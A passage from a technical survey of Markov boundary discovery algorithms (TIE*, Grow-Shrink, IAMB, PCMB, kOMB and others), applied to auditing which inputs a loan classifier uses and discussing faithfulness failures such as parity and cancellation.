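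Suppose a model declines everyone from the north and approves everyone from the south, east and west. Then {North} and {South, East, West} are both Markov boundaries. A common remedy is to drop one column before testing, but Bhaduri and colleagues point out that this works only if the dropped column doesn't matter. If the analyst dropped North, the other three columns would all appear to matter.

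They propose testing pairs instead. A column counts as important if, when paired with each other column in turn, the pair is informative given the remaining columns. North passes because, if an applicant is not from the east or west, the pair North and South determines the decision, and the same holds for North with East and North with West. South fails because, if an applicant is from neither the north nor the west, the model approves them whether they come from the south or the east. The procedure therefore returns {North}. A table with several categories needs pairs from within each category, and further constraints linking the columns can require testing three or more at once.

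Bhaduri and colleagues call a boundary trivial if it contains all the columns but one, because it carries the same information as the whole table. They prove that under mild conditions at most one boundary is non-trivial. In an exception they give, four shares add up to 1, and the target is the sum of the first two plus noise. The other two shares determine the same sum, so {1, 2} and {3, 4} are both boundaries. They expect this to be extremely rare in real data, because if the second share had a weight of 0.999 instead of 1, {3, 4} would no longer be a boundary.

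That is plausible for a disease or a chemical process, and for a model whose weights come from training. It is less convincing for a rule that people wrote, such as a limit on the combined share of debt held on credit cards and payday loans. The preference for the smaller boundary rests on parsimony. If the abundance of one gut microbe explains a cancer as well as the abundances of all the others combined, that microbe is the more plausible cause. Parsimony is weaker evidence about software, because a programmer could well have written a rule that approves applicants from the south, east or west.

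### Near-copies and rare cases

Suppose the two credit bureaus disagreed at random about one applicant in 1,000. Full support would hold again and {A, B} would be the only boundary in the population, but a sample might not show it. Only a high-income applicant with conflicting records can rule out {A, D}, and only one applicant in 2,000 fits that description. The probability that a random sample contains no such applicant is about 61% for 1,000 applications and about 0.7% for 10,000.

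Tran studies how many observations it takes to recover the boundaries when some of the evidence is rare. In one constructed set of three populations, where a rare type of case has probability ε, finding every boundary with an error probability of at most δ takes at least on the order of log(1/δ)/ε observations. The number needed to find the core does not depend on ε. The core is also safer to report from a sample, because an input in the sample's core is always in the population's core. For example, if two observed cases differ only in income and get different decisions, income stays in the core however much data is added. The list of boundaries can stay wrong until the rare cases appear. Tran looked for this gap between the core and the boundaries in seven real populations and found no clear instance, so it may be uncommon in practice.

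An unrepresentative population can also hide an input completely. Bhaduri and colleagues consider a target equal to the product of two inputs that are each 0 or 1. If the inputs always add to 1, the product is always 0 and the boundary is empty. Similarly, if a table covered only low-income applicants, every decision in it would be a refusal, and the lender's model would appear to use no inputs.

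### Algorithms that list several boundaries

Most blanket algorithms return one boundary even when there are several. *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity* (Statnikov and Aliferis, 2010) introduced TIE*, which looks for all of them. TIE* finds one boundary with an ordinary algorithm, removes some of the variables from the data and searches again. If the new set predicts the target as well as the original boundary, TIE* keeps it. It repeats this until no subsets are left to remove.

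On the loan data, the initial search might return {A, B}. With B removed, the search returns {A, D}, which predicts every decision correctly, so TIE* keeps it. With A removed, the best remaining set is home ownership and one of the credit records. This set predicts 95% of decisions correctly, so TIE* rejects it, although an auditor who tolerated a 5% error would accept it.

In a simulated test with 72 boundaries, TIE* recovered all of them, with 30 variables and with 1,000. A simpler method, which removes every variable in a boundary before searching again, found only one because all 72 shared a variable. On the loan data, that method would remove A along with B and so miss {A, D}. Statnikov and Aliferis also tested TIE* on simulated data that closely imitated real gene measurements. The number of equally predictive sets fell as the sample grew but then levelled off, so small samples explain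 only some of the multiplicity. Datasets with at least 4,500 samples still had between 160 and 644 such sets.

Statnikov and colleagues later developed TIE* into a family of algorithms and compared it with 26 other algorithms and variants on 15 datasets. They say that data with multiple boundaries are common in practice. *Extending greedy feature selection algorithms to multiple solutions* (Borboudakis and Tsamardinos, 2021) presents an alternative called TMFBS. TIE* starts a new search each time it removes variables, while TMFBS backtracks within a single search and so avoids repeating tests. TMFBS has the same theoretical guarantees as TIE* and was often orders of magnitude faster in the paper's experiments. Both algorithms rely on the underlying search finding a correct blanket in any reduced version of the table, and on an error-free test of whether two sets are equivalent.

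That second assumption is demanding for ordinary labels. Borboudakis and Tsamardinos point out that comparing accuracy is not enough, because an input can carry information about a label without changing the best guess, as home ownership does for repayment. An audit of an exact prediction avoids this problem, because a set of inputs is a blanket if and only if it predicts Ŷ without error. The auditor can rule out a set by finding two rows that have the same values for those inputs but different decisions. Finding no such pair in a sample does not prove that none exists.

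No algorithm can reduce the number of boundaries, which can be very large. If a model uses 20 inputs and each has one copy, there are 2²⁰ boundaries, more than a million. Borboudakis and Tsamardinos recommend limiting the search and representing the results as a compact graph. Each path through the graph gives a boundary, and a node on the path may offer a choice between sets. For the loan model, the path would have one node for A and another for "B or D".

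### Reporting a class of equivalent sets

An auditor should report every equivalent set, here {A, B} and {A, D}. Borboudakis and Tsamardinos propose four terms for the inputs, which apply to the loan data as follows.

| Input | Category | What the records establish about the code |
|---|---|---|
| A, income | indispensable: in every boundary | it reads A |
| B and D, credit records | replaceable: in some boundaries but not all | it reads at least one of them |
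| C, home ownership | redundant: informative in some contexts but in no boundary | no sign that it reads C |
| E, coin flip | irrelevant: never informative | no sign that it reads E |

The last two rows hold only for applicants whose credit records agree across bureaus. For these applicants, neither home ownership nor the coin flip changes a decision, but the code could still use the coin flip to decide cases where the records conflict. The report should therefore state which combinations of inputs never occur in the data.

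Reporting only one set could mislead whoever acts on the audit. If the lender had no right to use the second bureau's data, reporting only {A, B} would make it appear compliant, while reporting only {A, D} would make it appear in violation. An algorithm that returns one boundary may choose between them arbitrarily. *Select Small Non‐Coding RNAs Are Determinants of Survival in Older Adults* instead used TIE* to extract every boundary for survival over each period it studied, then estimated the range of each variable's effect across those boundaries.

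## How search algorithms find a Markov boundary

Methods such as TIE* list several boundaries by repeatedly running a search that finds one. Trying every possible set of inputs is rarely feasible, because 40 inputs already form about a trillion sets. Most searches instead build up a set one input at a time and then prune it. A simple example is Grow-Shrink, which Margaritis and Thrun introduced in *Bayesian Network Induction via Local Neighborhoods* (1999). With the prediction Ŷ as the target, it runs as follows:

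```
S ← empty set
Grow:    while some input X outside S is dependent on Ŷ given S,
             add X to S
Shrink:  while some input X in S is independent of Ŷ given the rest of S,
             remove X from S
Return S
```

Each "dependent" or "independent" is the result of a statistical test on the records. The example below assumes that the tests make no errors.

### Grow-Shrink on the loan data

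Suppose the search goes through the lender's columns in the order C (home ownership), E (coin flip), A (income), B (first bureau) and D (second bureau).

| Test | Phase | Input | Given | Approval rates in the records | Result | S afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | grow | C | nothing | 0.45 for owners, 0.05 for others | add | {C} |
| 2 | grow | E | C | the same for heads and tails | reject | {C} |
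| 3 | grow | A | C | among owners, 0.5 with a high income, 0 without | add | {A, C} |
| 4 | grow | B | A, C | with a high income, 1 if the record is clean, 0 if not | add | {A, B, C} |
| 5 | grow | D | A, B, C | no difference | reject | {A, B, C} |
| 6 | grow | E | A, B, C | no difference | reject | {A, B, C} |
| 7 | shrink | C | A, B | no difference | remove | {A, B} |
| 8 | shrink | A | B | with a clean record, 1 with a high income, 0 without | keep | {A, B} |
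| 9 | shrink | B | A | with a high income, 1 if the record is clean, 0 if not | keep | {A, B} |

The search takes nine tests and returns {A, B}. Home ownership enters S because the search tests it before income, and the shrinking phase removes it. The search must test the coin flip again because S has changed since the first test, and an input that adds nothing to a small set may add something to a larger one.

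If D comes before B, the search adds D at the fourth test, rejects B at the fifth and returns {A, D}, because each record is redundant once the other is in the set. Margaritis and Thrun give two equal variables as an example of a "pathological" situation, which they assume does not occur.

### How conditioning uses up the records

According to Margaritis and Thrun, the number of tests grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. The size of the conditioning sets is a more serious limit. A test that conditions on k yes/no inputs compares applicants within 2ᵏ groups. Test 7 splits the 1,000 applicants into four groups of 250. Tests 5 and 6 split them into eight groups, four of which have only 25 applicants each.

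In *Towards Scalable and Data Efficient Learning of Markov Boundaries*, Peña, Nilsson and colleagues (2006) follow a common rule that a test is reliable only with at least five records per degree of freedom. A test between a yes/no input and a yes/no prediction has one degree of freedom per group.

| Yes/no inputs in the conditioning set | Groups | Records the rule requires | Average group size with 1,000 records |
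|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 8 | 40 | 125 |
| 7 | 128 | 640 | about 8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5,120 | about 1 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 5,242,880 | about 0.001 |

The algorithms that Peña and colleagues study skip any test that breaks the rule. With 1,000 records, a search that conditions on all the inputs it has selected so far could never add a ninth yes/no input. If the model used 12 inputs, the search would miss at least four, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the model ignores those. The limit is lower when inputs have more values. If every input has five, 1,000 records allow a conditioning set of only two inputs.

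Later algorithms are designed to keep the conditioning sets small, either by choosing candidates in a better order or by conditioning on only part of the current set.

### IAMB and the order of candidates

Grow-Shrink considers candidates in a fixed order, usually by how strongly each one is associated with the target on its own. In *Algorithms for Large Scale Markov Blanket Discovery*, Tsamardinos and Aliferis (2003) present IAMB (incremental association Markov blanket), which re-ranks the remaining candidates after each addition and adds the one most informative about the target given the inputs already selected.

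The loan decision has an entropy, or uncertainty, of 0.81 bits. Income alone removes 0.31 bits, as does either credit record, while home ownership removes 0.17 and the coin flip removes none. If IAMB breaks the tie in favour of income, 0.5 bits remain. Either credit record (B or D) then removes all the remaining uncertainty and home ownership removes none, so IAMB adds one of the credit records and stops. It makes 14 calculations instead of nine because it reassesses every remaining input at each step, but it never conditions on more than two inputs.

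A fixed ranking by the first set of numbers would have worked equally well here. Tsamardinos and Aliferis expect the changing ranking to help mainly when the boundary includes other parents of the target's children. Such a parent may have almost no association with the target until the shared child is in the set, so Grow-Shrink reaches it late, after many false candidates have entered. They tested this on random networks of 50 to 1,000 variables, scoring each method by the area under the ROC curve, where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. IAMB averaged 92.3 and Grow-Shrink 86.6 when the boundary contained one such parent, compared with 86.7 and 74.2 when it contained four.

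A prediction normally has no children, so IAMB helps an audit less than these figures suggest. Both algorithms also have a weakness that does affect audits. If the table includes a second lender's decisions, which match the first lender's 95% of the time, the search adds that column first because it is more informative than income or either credit record. The search removes it only in the shrinking phase, after conditioning on three inputs when two would have been enough.

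Peña and colleagues address this weakness with KIAMB, which picks the best candidate from a random selection of the informative ones. Repeated runs choose from different candidates, and some avoid the misleading column. They can also return different boundaries. On the loan data, some runs would return {A, B} and others {A, D}.

On real data, the selected features can vary greatly from run to run. Peña and colleagues ran KIAMB 114 times on a drug-design dataset with 139,351 yes/no features and 1,909 compounds, only 42 of which bound to the target site. The runs returned 85 different sets of four to seven features. A simple classifier scored 69% when trained on the best sets, one percentage point above the winner of a public competition on the same data, but less than 53% when trained on 16 others. Peña and colleagues therefore recommend treating each set as a hypothesis to validate on other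 data.

### HITON-MB, PCMB and smaller conditioning sets

HITON-MB, also from 2003, conditions on subsets of its current candidates. It first searches for the target's parents and children, discarding a candidate as soon as any subset of the others makes it independent of the target. For example, it discards home ownership after conditioning on income alone, however many other inputs are in the set. A second stage searches for the children's other parents, but an audit of a prediction does not need them.

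Peña and colleagues show that HITON-MB can return the wrong boundary even when the graph is faithful and every test is correct. In one of their examples, the first stage keeps a descendant of the target that is not a child. In another, the second stage omits another parent of one of the target's children. Neither mistake can occur when the target is a prediction with no descendants.

Their algorithm, PCMB (parents and children based Markov boundary), fixes both mistakes. It also conditions on subsets, but keeps a candidate as a parent or child only if a second search, with that candidate as the target, returns the original target. In one test, the target was a variable with a boundary of 68 in a network of 441 variables. With 500 records, PCMB found all 68. IAMB found about 4% of them, because it has to condition on nearly the whole boundary to find the last members.

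This saving depends on being able to rule out each unused input by conditioning on a small set of other inputs. Conditioning on income is enough to rule out home ownership, but ruling out the second lender's decisions requires conditioning on both income and credit record. Ruling out a column that summarised 20 of the model's inputs could require conditioning on all 20.

PCMB also fails on the loan data because of its second search. It first finds income and one of the credit records, say B, and then searches with B as the target. Since D is a copy of B, the lender's decision adds nothing about B once D is known, so this second search does not return the decision. PCMB therefore discards B. It has already discarded D, so it returns income alone, which is not a Markov blanket.

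### Assumptions behind the proofs

PCMB's proof assumes faithfulness, so its failure does not contradict the proof. Peña and colleagues prove that IAMB needs only the composition property. The growing phase ends when no single input outside S is informative given S. Under the composition property, the remaining inputs are then also uninformative together, so S is a blanket, and the shrinking phase reduces it to a boundary. The argument holds whatever order the candidates are added in, so it also covers Grow-Shrink. The loan data satisfy the composition property for the target, so both algorithms return a correct boundary despite the copied column.

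The composition property is still a real restriction. Tsamardinos and Aliferis point out that Grow-Shrink can fail even when the Markov boundary is unique, as it does in the earlier example of two coins.

| Algorithm | Order of candidates | Conditions on | Proved correct under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow-Shrink | fixed | the whole current set | faithfulness; the proof for IAMB extends to it |
| IAMB | updated at each step | the whole current set | composition property |
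| KIAMB | partly random | the whole current set | composition property |
| HITON-MB | fixed | subsets of the current set | original proof, under faithfulness, has errors |
| PCMB | updated at each step | subsets of the current set | faithfulness |

All of these proofs also assume that every test result is correct. With few records, a search can fail even when the graph is faithful. Lee and colleagues generated data in which a target is 1 when exactly one of three inputs is 1, with a 10% error rate. Grow-Shrink found 28% of the boundary members from 100 records and all of them from 1,000.

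### Recovery in 3,450 artificial tasks

Wan and colleagues tested such searches on wider tables. Each of their 3,450 tasks has 1,000 records and between 40 and 1,000 features, generated from a random graph with one of six types of equation. The median gain from using only the true boundary ranged from 2% to 35% across prediction methods, as follows.

| Prediction method | Median reduction in error |
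|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 35% |
| Neural network | 24% |
| TabICL, pre-trained on synthetic tables | 18% |
| TabPFN, pre-trained on synthetic tables | 12% |
| XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees | 4% |
| LASSO | 2% |

XGBoost and LASSO gain little because they already select features during training. The gains were small below 200 features and largest in wide tables where most columns were redundant.

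Wan and colleagues then estimated the boundary with the algorithms Grow-Shrink, HITON-MB and GES. GES searches for the best-scoring graph of all the variables. In the results below, precision is the share of returned features that belong to the boundary, recall is the share of boundary features that the algorithm returns, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

| Features | Algorithm | F1 | Precision | Recall |
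|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Grow-Shrink | 0.737 | 0.844 | 0.691 |
| 40 | HITON-MB | 0.523 | 0.764 | 0.432 |
| 40 | GES | 0.438 | 0.826 | 0.330 |
| 100 | Grow-Shrink | 0.623 | 0.711 | 0.610 |
| 100 | HITON-MB | 0.253 | 0.576 | 0.180 |
| 100 | GES | no run finished | | |
| 200 | Grow-Shrink | 0.633 | 0.570 | 0.752 |
| 200 | HITON-MB | 0.588 | 0.818 | 0.485 |

HITON-MB probably did better at 200 features than at 100 because the graphs with 200 or more features were much sparser. None of the algorithms finished within the computing budget on tables with many more than 200 features, so they gave no estimates for the tables where knowing the true boundary would have helped most.

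The estimated boundaries often made predictions worse. At 200 features, using just the features in Grow-Shrink's estimate instead of all the features improved ridge regression in 98.9% of tasks but TabPFN in 37.4%. HITON-MB's estimates improved TabPFN in at most 5% of tasks at every size.

The main reason is the one already noted, that missed features cost more than extra ones. This was true in every comparison that Wan and colleagues report, and for ordinary linear regression on Gaussian data they derive why. If a set of p features contains the whole boundary, estimating its coefficients from n records adds an expected error of

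σ²p / (n − p − 1),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. With 1,000 records, this is about 0.25σ² for 200 features and 0.02σ² for a boundary of 20. The cost of extra features therefore shrinks as the data grow. A missing feature adds an error equal to the part of its contribution that the other features cannot reproduce, and more data do not reduce that.

The ranking of the algorithms may not hold for other data. Lee and colleagues compared them on four standard networks of discrete variables, with 5,000 records each, and HITON-MB beat Grow-Shrink on all four. On Alarm, a medical network, HITON-MB had an F1 score of 0.76 and Grow-Shrink 0.34. One likely reason is that Grow-Shrink conditions on more variables at once. When the variables are discrete, this splits the records into smaller groups and makes the tests less reliable. Wan and colleagues used continuous variables, and some tests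 for these avoid the splitting by assuming a particular form of relationship.

### From noisy labels to a model's predictions

With 200 features, HITON-MB missed more than half of the boundary on average. If a lender's model had 200 inputs and used a protected attribute, a search with that recall could easily omit the attribute, and the model would appear not to use it. Inputs with small effects are usually the hardest to detect, and a protected attribute may well be one of them. An auditor who can check candidates by another method should therefore accept more false ones in exchange for fewer omissions.

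The measured losses in accuracy and the gains from using the true boundary both concern newly trained predictors, so they do not apply to an auditor who is not training one.

The targets also differ. Wan and colleagues used noisy numerical variables, whose boundaries could include children and the children's other parents. A classifier's prediction normally has no children, and it has no noise, so two rows that match on a set of inputs but have different predictions are enough to reject that set. This should make the boundary easier to recover, although these experiments do not measure by how much. But a trained neural network may give every column some weight, in which case the boundary of its score can include every column and a shorter list can only be an approximation.

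### Learned selectors

Two methods from early 2026 replace the usual tests with neural networks. *Zero-Flow Encoders* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each input by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and trains the gates to be as small as possible while the gated inputs still carry all the information about the target.

Wang and colleagues measure this with rectified flow, a technique from image generation that learns how to move points from one distribution to another. Training pairs random points from the two distributions and joins each pair with a straight line. The learned velocity at a location is the average over the lines that pass through it. If the distributions are identical, every line has an equally likely counterpart in the opposite direction, so the average velocity halfway along is zero. Wang and colleagues prove the converse, that the distributions are identical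 if the halfway velocity is zero. They compare the target's distribution given all the inputs with its distribution given only the gated inputs. If the halfway velocity is zero, the two match, so the gated inputs are by definition a Markov blanket.

The theorem alone does not determine which gates should close. The gates never reach exactly zero, and an input multiplied by 0.01 still contains all its information. The selection therefore relies on the network's limited ability to use very small signals, and on a cutoff, which was 0.1 in one experiment.

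With this method, one trained network can produce gates for many targets, including some it did not see in training. Wang and colleagues tested the method on 2,048 samples of 64 variables arranged in a chain, and measured how well it recovered the links between them. The scores are areas under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect.

| Data | Sequence network (LSTM) | General network | PC algorithm | Graphical lasso |
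|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Nonparanormal | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Truncated Gaussian | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

PC is a constraint-based search, which here used a test designed for linear relationships, and graphical lasso fits a sparse Gaussian model. The sequence network did best because it is designed for data in which neighbouring variables are related, as they were in the chain. The columns of a lender's table have no such order, so the general network's results are a better guide to performance on that table. On the nonparanormal data, the general network barely beat graphical lasso, but it trained in 30 seconds, while PC with a more flexible test would have taken an estimated 24 hours on the same processor.

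Nguyen, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Autoregressive Flows for Markov Boundary Learning*, keep the growing and shrinking phases and use a neural network to estimate the target's entropy given any set of variables. The growing phase adds the variable that lowers this entropy most, and the shrinking phase removes those that make almost no difference. Their proof that the search finds the boundary still assumes faithfulness and a network that estimates every entropy accurately.

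Both methods are designed for continuous variables, so they do not apply directly to a yes/no decision. The entropy method also has trouble with a continuous score that is an exact function of its inputs, because the score's entropy given those inputs is minus infinity, which no estimate can reach. Adding a little independent random noise to the decision or the score would make it continuous and its entropy finite without changing its boundary. But the auditor could then no longer reject a set of inputs just because two records conflict.

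## Faithfulness failures from parity and cancellation

Grow-Shrink and IAMB stop when no single remaining input is informative, so they rely on the composition property to rule out inputs that are informative only together. Boege (2025), in *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence*, states the property for any sets of variables. For two inputs X and W and a set S of inputs already selected, it reads:

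if Ŷ ⊥ X | S and Ŷ ⊥ W | S, then Ŷ ⊥ {X, W} | S.

Boege shows that composition is the converse of the intersection property. Under composition, two inputs that are each uninformative on their own are also uninformative given each other, and under intersection the reverse holds. Neither property holds in every distribution.

### A rule that hides every input

Suppose the lender's model now approves an applicant when exactly one of income (A) and the first bureau's record (B) equals 1. The rule makes little commercial sense, but a decision tree or a neural network can represent it.

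| Income | First bureau | Applicants | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | B = 1 | 250 | decline |
| A = 1 | B = 0 | 250 | approve |
| A = 0 | B = 1 | 250 | approve |
| A = 0 | B = 0 | 250 | decline |

The model approves half of the applicants with a high income and half of the others. Its approval rate is also one half for applicants with and without a clean record, for home owners and tenants, and for heads and tails. Grow-Shrink and IAMB both test all five inputs, find no dependence and return the empty set.

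An auditor can tell that this result is wrong. The prediction is an exact function of the inputs, so if the empty set were a blanket, every applicant would get the same decision. But this check does not show which inputs are missing.

Boege's analysis suggests that an auditor could look for pairs of inputs that become related once the decision is known. When two variables are each uninformative about a target, the information they carry together about the target cannot exceed the information they share with each other once the target is known. Here both amounts are one bit. Income and credit record are unrelated in the whole population, but among approved applicants each determines the other.

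### Parity over more inputs

The new rule is XOR, the two-input case of parity. Parity equals 1 when an odd number of its k inputs equal 1. If the inputs are independent fair coin flips, the output is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 given any k − 1 of them. A search therefore has to consider all k inputs together, and 100 inputs form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 75 million sets of five.

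Parity hides the inputs completely only if they are balanced. Let qⱼ be the probability that input j equals 1. If the inputs are independent, the approval rate for Xᵢ = 1 minus the rate for Xᵢ = 0 is the product of (1 − 2qⱼ) over all other inputs j. If every qⱼ is 0.6, each input is informative on its own, but the size of this difference shrinks quickly as k grows. The last column below uses the rough rule that the standard error of the difference is 1/√N for N records.

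| Inputs in the parity rule | Gap in approval rates | Records needed for the gap to reach two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 2,500 |
| 4 | 0.008 | 62,500 |
| 5 | 0.0016 | about 1.6 million |

### k-order faithfulness

Lee and colleagues propose an assumption that allows for parity. A graph is k-order faithful to a distribution if, whenever a set S fails to separate two variables in the graph, there is a set Z of at most k other variables such that the two are dependent given Z together with any subset of S. For the exactly-one rule, k = 1 is enough, because income becomes informative once the credit record is known. Parity over three inputs needs k = 2. 2-adjacency faithfulness, an earlier assumption with a similar purpose, covers parity over two inputs but not three.

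Order 0 is stricter than ordinary faithfulness. It does not allow for dependences that appear only once a collider is known.

The kOMB algorithm modifies Grow-Shrink. In the growing phase, for each candidate and each set Z of up to k other inputs, selected or not, it tests whether the target depends on the candidate given Z. If it does, and conditioning on up to l further selected inputs never removes the dependence, kOMB adds the candidate and the members of Z that contribute to the dependence. The shrinking phase removes an input if no suitable Z exists among the other selected inputs. The proof of correctness also assumes that conditioning sets of size l are large enough and that the tests make no errors.

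With k = l = 1 and the columns in the same order as before, kOMB finds no input that is informative on its own. It then conditions on home ownership and finds that the first bureau's record matters. Among home owners, the model approves 90% of those with a recent default and 10% of those with a clean record, because most home owners have a high income. kOMB therefore adds home ownership and the first bureau's record together. It adds income next, then removes home ownership in the shrinking phase, leaving {A, B}.

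For n variables, N records and at most K selected inputs, the running time is at most on the order of

n^(k+1) · K^(k+l+1) · N.

Each increase of 1 in k multiplies this bound by nK, which is 1,000 for 100 variables and ten selected inputs.

### The experiment with "exactly one of three"

Lee and colleagues tested kOMB on the noisy function mentioned earlier, which has three fair coins as inputs and a 10% error rate. This distribution is faithful, so any failure comes from the limited sample. Every method had to find the boundary of each of the four variables in ten separate samples.

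| Method | Recall, 100 records | Recall, 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Grow-Shrink | 28.3% | 100% |
| kOMB, order 0 | 28.3% | 100% |
| kOMB, order 1 | 77.5% | 100% |
| kOMB, order 2 | 100% | 100% |

The probabilities explain most of this pattern. On its own, a coin changes the probability that the target is 1 from 0.5 to 0.3. With 100 records, that gap is about two standard errors, and the test used, at the 1% level, needs about 2.6. Once the other two coins are known, changing the third moves the probability between 0.1 and 0.9, unless both of the others are 1. This effect is large enough to detect even in small groups of records.

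For three-input parity with 100 records, Grow-Shrink had an average F1 score of 0.03. The score was 0.05 at order 1 and 1 at order 2. When the target was 1 only if all three coins were 1, order 1 raised the score from 0.41 to 0.62, and order 2 did not raise it further.

These experiments have no irrelevant inputs, so they cannot measure how often a method wrongly includes one. The boundary of each variable consists of the other three, so a method that always returned every other variable would score 100%. With 100 inputs, there are 9,900 ways to test one input given one other. If none of the inputs mattered, about 99 of these tests would still be significant at the 1% level. Testing at order 2, where each input is tested given two others, adds 485,100 tests, of which about 4,850 would be significant by chance.

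Lee and colleagues also ran kOMB on the four standard networks mentioned earlier. They report that order 2 beat order 1 on Alarm and Insurance, whose variables have few values, and did worse on Mildew and Barley, whose variables have many. But this comparison raises l along with k. Their full results separate the two:

| Network | F1, k = 1, l = 1 | F1, k = 1, l = 2 | F1, k = 2, l = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
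| Alarm | 0.780 | 0.819 | 0.821 |
| Insurance | 0.714 | 0.734 | 0.734 |
| Mildew | 0.622 | 0.436 | 0.436 |
| Barley | 0.516 | 0.313 | 0.313 |

With l fixed at 2, raising the order from 1 to 2 changes almost nothing, so nearly all of the difference comes from l. These networks therefore give little evidence that higher-order parity is common, although they represent real-world variables, not the outputs of trained models. Raising the order also slowed the search on Barley from an average of 12 seconds to 336, and at order 3 no search finished within 30 minutes.

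### Cancellation

An input can also be independent of the prediction because it affects the prediction in two ways that cancel out. Suppose X₁ is an applicant's debt a year ago, X₂ is the debt now, and the model's score is X₁ − X₂, the amount by which the debt has fallen. Suppose also that X₂ = X₁ + noise, where the noise is independent of X₁. The score then equals minus the noise, so it is independent of X₁ even though the model uses X₁. The score does depend on X₁ given X₂. Among applicants who owe 5,000 now, those who owed more a year ago have higher scores.

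Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, give the general formula for three variables with linear effects. If aᵢⱼ is the direct effect of Xᵢ on Xⱼ and X₁ has a variance of 1, then

cov(X₁, X₃) = a₁₃ + a₁₂a₂₃.

With the score as X₃, the direct effect is 1 and the effect through X₂ is 1 × (−1) = −1, so they sum to zero. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (Boeken, Forré and Mooij, 2024) gives an everyday example. Opening a window lets in cold air but also makes a thermostat turn up the heating, so the room temperature stays the same.

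Cancellation violates faithfulness, but in this example it does not violate the composition property. Current debt is informative on its own, so Grow-Shrink adds it, then tests past debt again and adds that too. The first stage of HITON-MB discards past debt because past debt on its own is independent of the score. The second stage, which looks for other parents of the target's children, would recover past debt, which becomes informative once current debt is known. An auditor who skips that stage because predictions have no children would report only current debt.

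Grow-Shrink has the same protection for any additive score, meaning a sum of terms that each use one input. If the score is g₁(X₁) + … + gₙ(Xₙ) and has a finite variance, then

var(score) = cov(score, g₁(X₁)) + … + cov(score, gₙ(Xₙ)).

If the score varies, at least one covariance on the right is non-zero, so at least one input is informative on its own. The same equation holds among applicants who match on the inputs already selected, so the growing phase cannot stop while the score varies within such a group. The argument also works for a class that depends on whether the score exceeds a threshold, because the class and the score have a positive covariance. With error-free tests, Grow-Shrink therefore finds a blanket for any logistic regression without interaction terms, however its inputs are related. Parity requires an interaction between inputs, which trees and neural networks can learn.

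### Near-violations in finite samples

When records are limited, a search can fail even if effects only nearly cancel. Uhler and colleagues study a stronger assumption, λ-strong-faithfulness. It requires that whenever a graph leaves two variables connected given a set of others, their partial correlation given that set is larger than λ in absolute value. They generated random graphs, drew the direct effects uniformly between −1 and 1, and counted how often the assumption failed. The table below shows the results for ten variables with about two neighbours each. Its last column applies the same rough rule as before to a correlation of size λ.

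| λ | Share of networks that violate the assumption | Records needed for λ to reach two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | nearly 100% | 400 |
| 0.01 | about 90% | 40,000 |
| 0.001 | about 70% | 4 million |

Each possible cancellation corresponds to a surface in the space of direct effects. The surface has no volume, but the region near it does, and larger and denser graphs have more such surfaces. When Uhler and colleagues excluded weak direct effects, near-violations became much rarer in trees, where only one path joins any two variables. Excluding them made little difference in dense graphs, because strong effects can also cancel when there are many paths.

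These figures overstate the problem for an audit because they include near-violations between any two variables, while an audit needs only the tests that involve the prediction. Uhler and colleagues also point out that faithfulness is unnecessary when the order of the variables is known, because an analyst can then test each direct effect given the other earlier variables. A prediction always comes last, so an auditor can test each input given all the others. This avoids cancellation but brings back the problems of copied columns and large conditioning sets.

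The composition property also has near-violations. *Probably approximately correct high-dimensional causal effect estimation given a valid adjustment set* (2024) contains a proof that faithfulness implies composition, and an example in which an approximate version fails even though the distribution is faithful. A parity rule with two independent inputs that each equal 1 with probability 0.501 behaves similarly. Each input alone changes the approval rate by only 0.2 percentage points, but together they determine the decision.

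### The argument that exact violations have measure zero

The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact violations almost never occur. *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks* (Meek 2013, first published in 1995) proves this for discrete variables. An independence that the graph does not imply holds only if the network's probabilities satisfy a particular polynomial equation, whose solutions have zero volume. For the exactly-one rule with independent inputs, income is uninformative only if 1 − 2q = 0, where q is the share of applicants with a clean record. If q came from any smooth distribution, the chance that it equals exactly 0.5 would be zero. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012) calls this a frequently used defence of the assumption, and perhaps the most powerful one.

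Boeken and colleagues extend the result to networks of any form. Among all the distributions that satisfy the Markov condition for a graph, the faithful ones are "open and dense", meaning that a faithful distribution stays faithful after any small enough change, and every unfaithful distribution has faithful ones arbitrarily close to it. They also warn that "typical" has several mathematical definitions, and that a set can be small under one and large under another.

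Meek's theorem does not apply directly to a classifier. In the theorem, the probability of the target given its parents can take any value between 0 and 1, but a classifier sets every such probability to exactly 0 or 1. Networks with only these probabilities themselves have zero volume in the space of possible parameters.

We can adapt the defence by fixing the model and letting the input frequencies vary. If the inputs are independent and each is 0 or 1, the effect of any used input on the approval rate is a polynomial in the frequencies of the others, and this polynomial is not identically zero. Randomly drawn frequencies would therefore make every used input informative on its own. But some real frequencies are fixed by definition. For example, if "high income" means above the median, half of the applicants have it.

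Meek himself concludes that, for learning from data, the interesting problem is near-violations, and these have positive volume.

### Training a model to be independent of an attribute

Some training methods push the parameters towards independence, which violates another assumption of the measure-zero argument. Adversarial debiasing, for example, adds a second loss that penalises dependence between a chosen variable and the network's internal representation, which can include its predictions. *Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (Reimers, Bodesheim et al., 2021) describes losses based on mutual information, a kernel-based measure of dependence, and the maximum correlation between functions of the two variables.

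A linear score shows what such a penalty can do. Let X₁ be a protected attribute, let X₂ = X₁ + noise as before, and let the score be w₁X₁ + w₂X₂. Then

cov(score, X₁) = (w₁ + w₂) · var(X₁).

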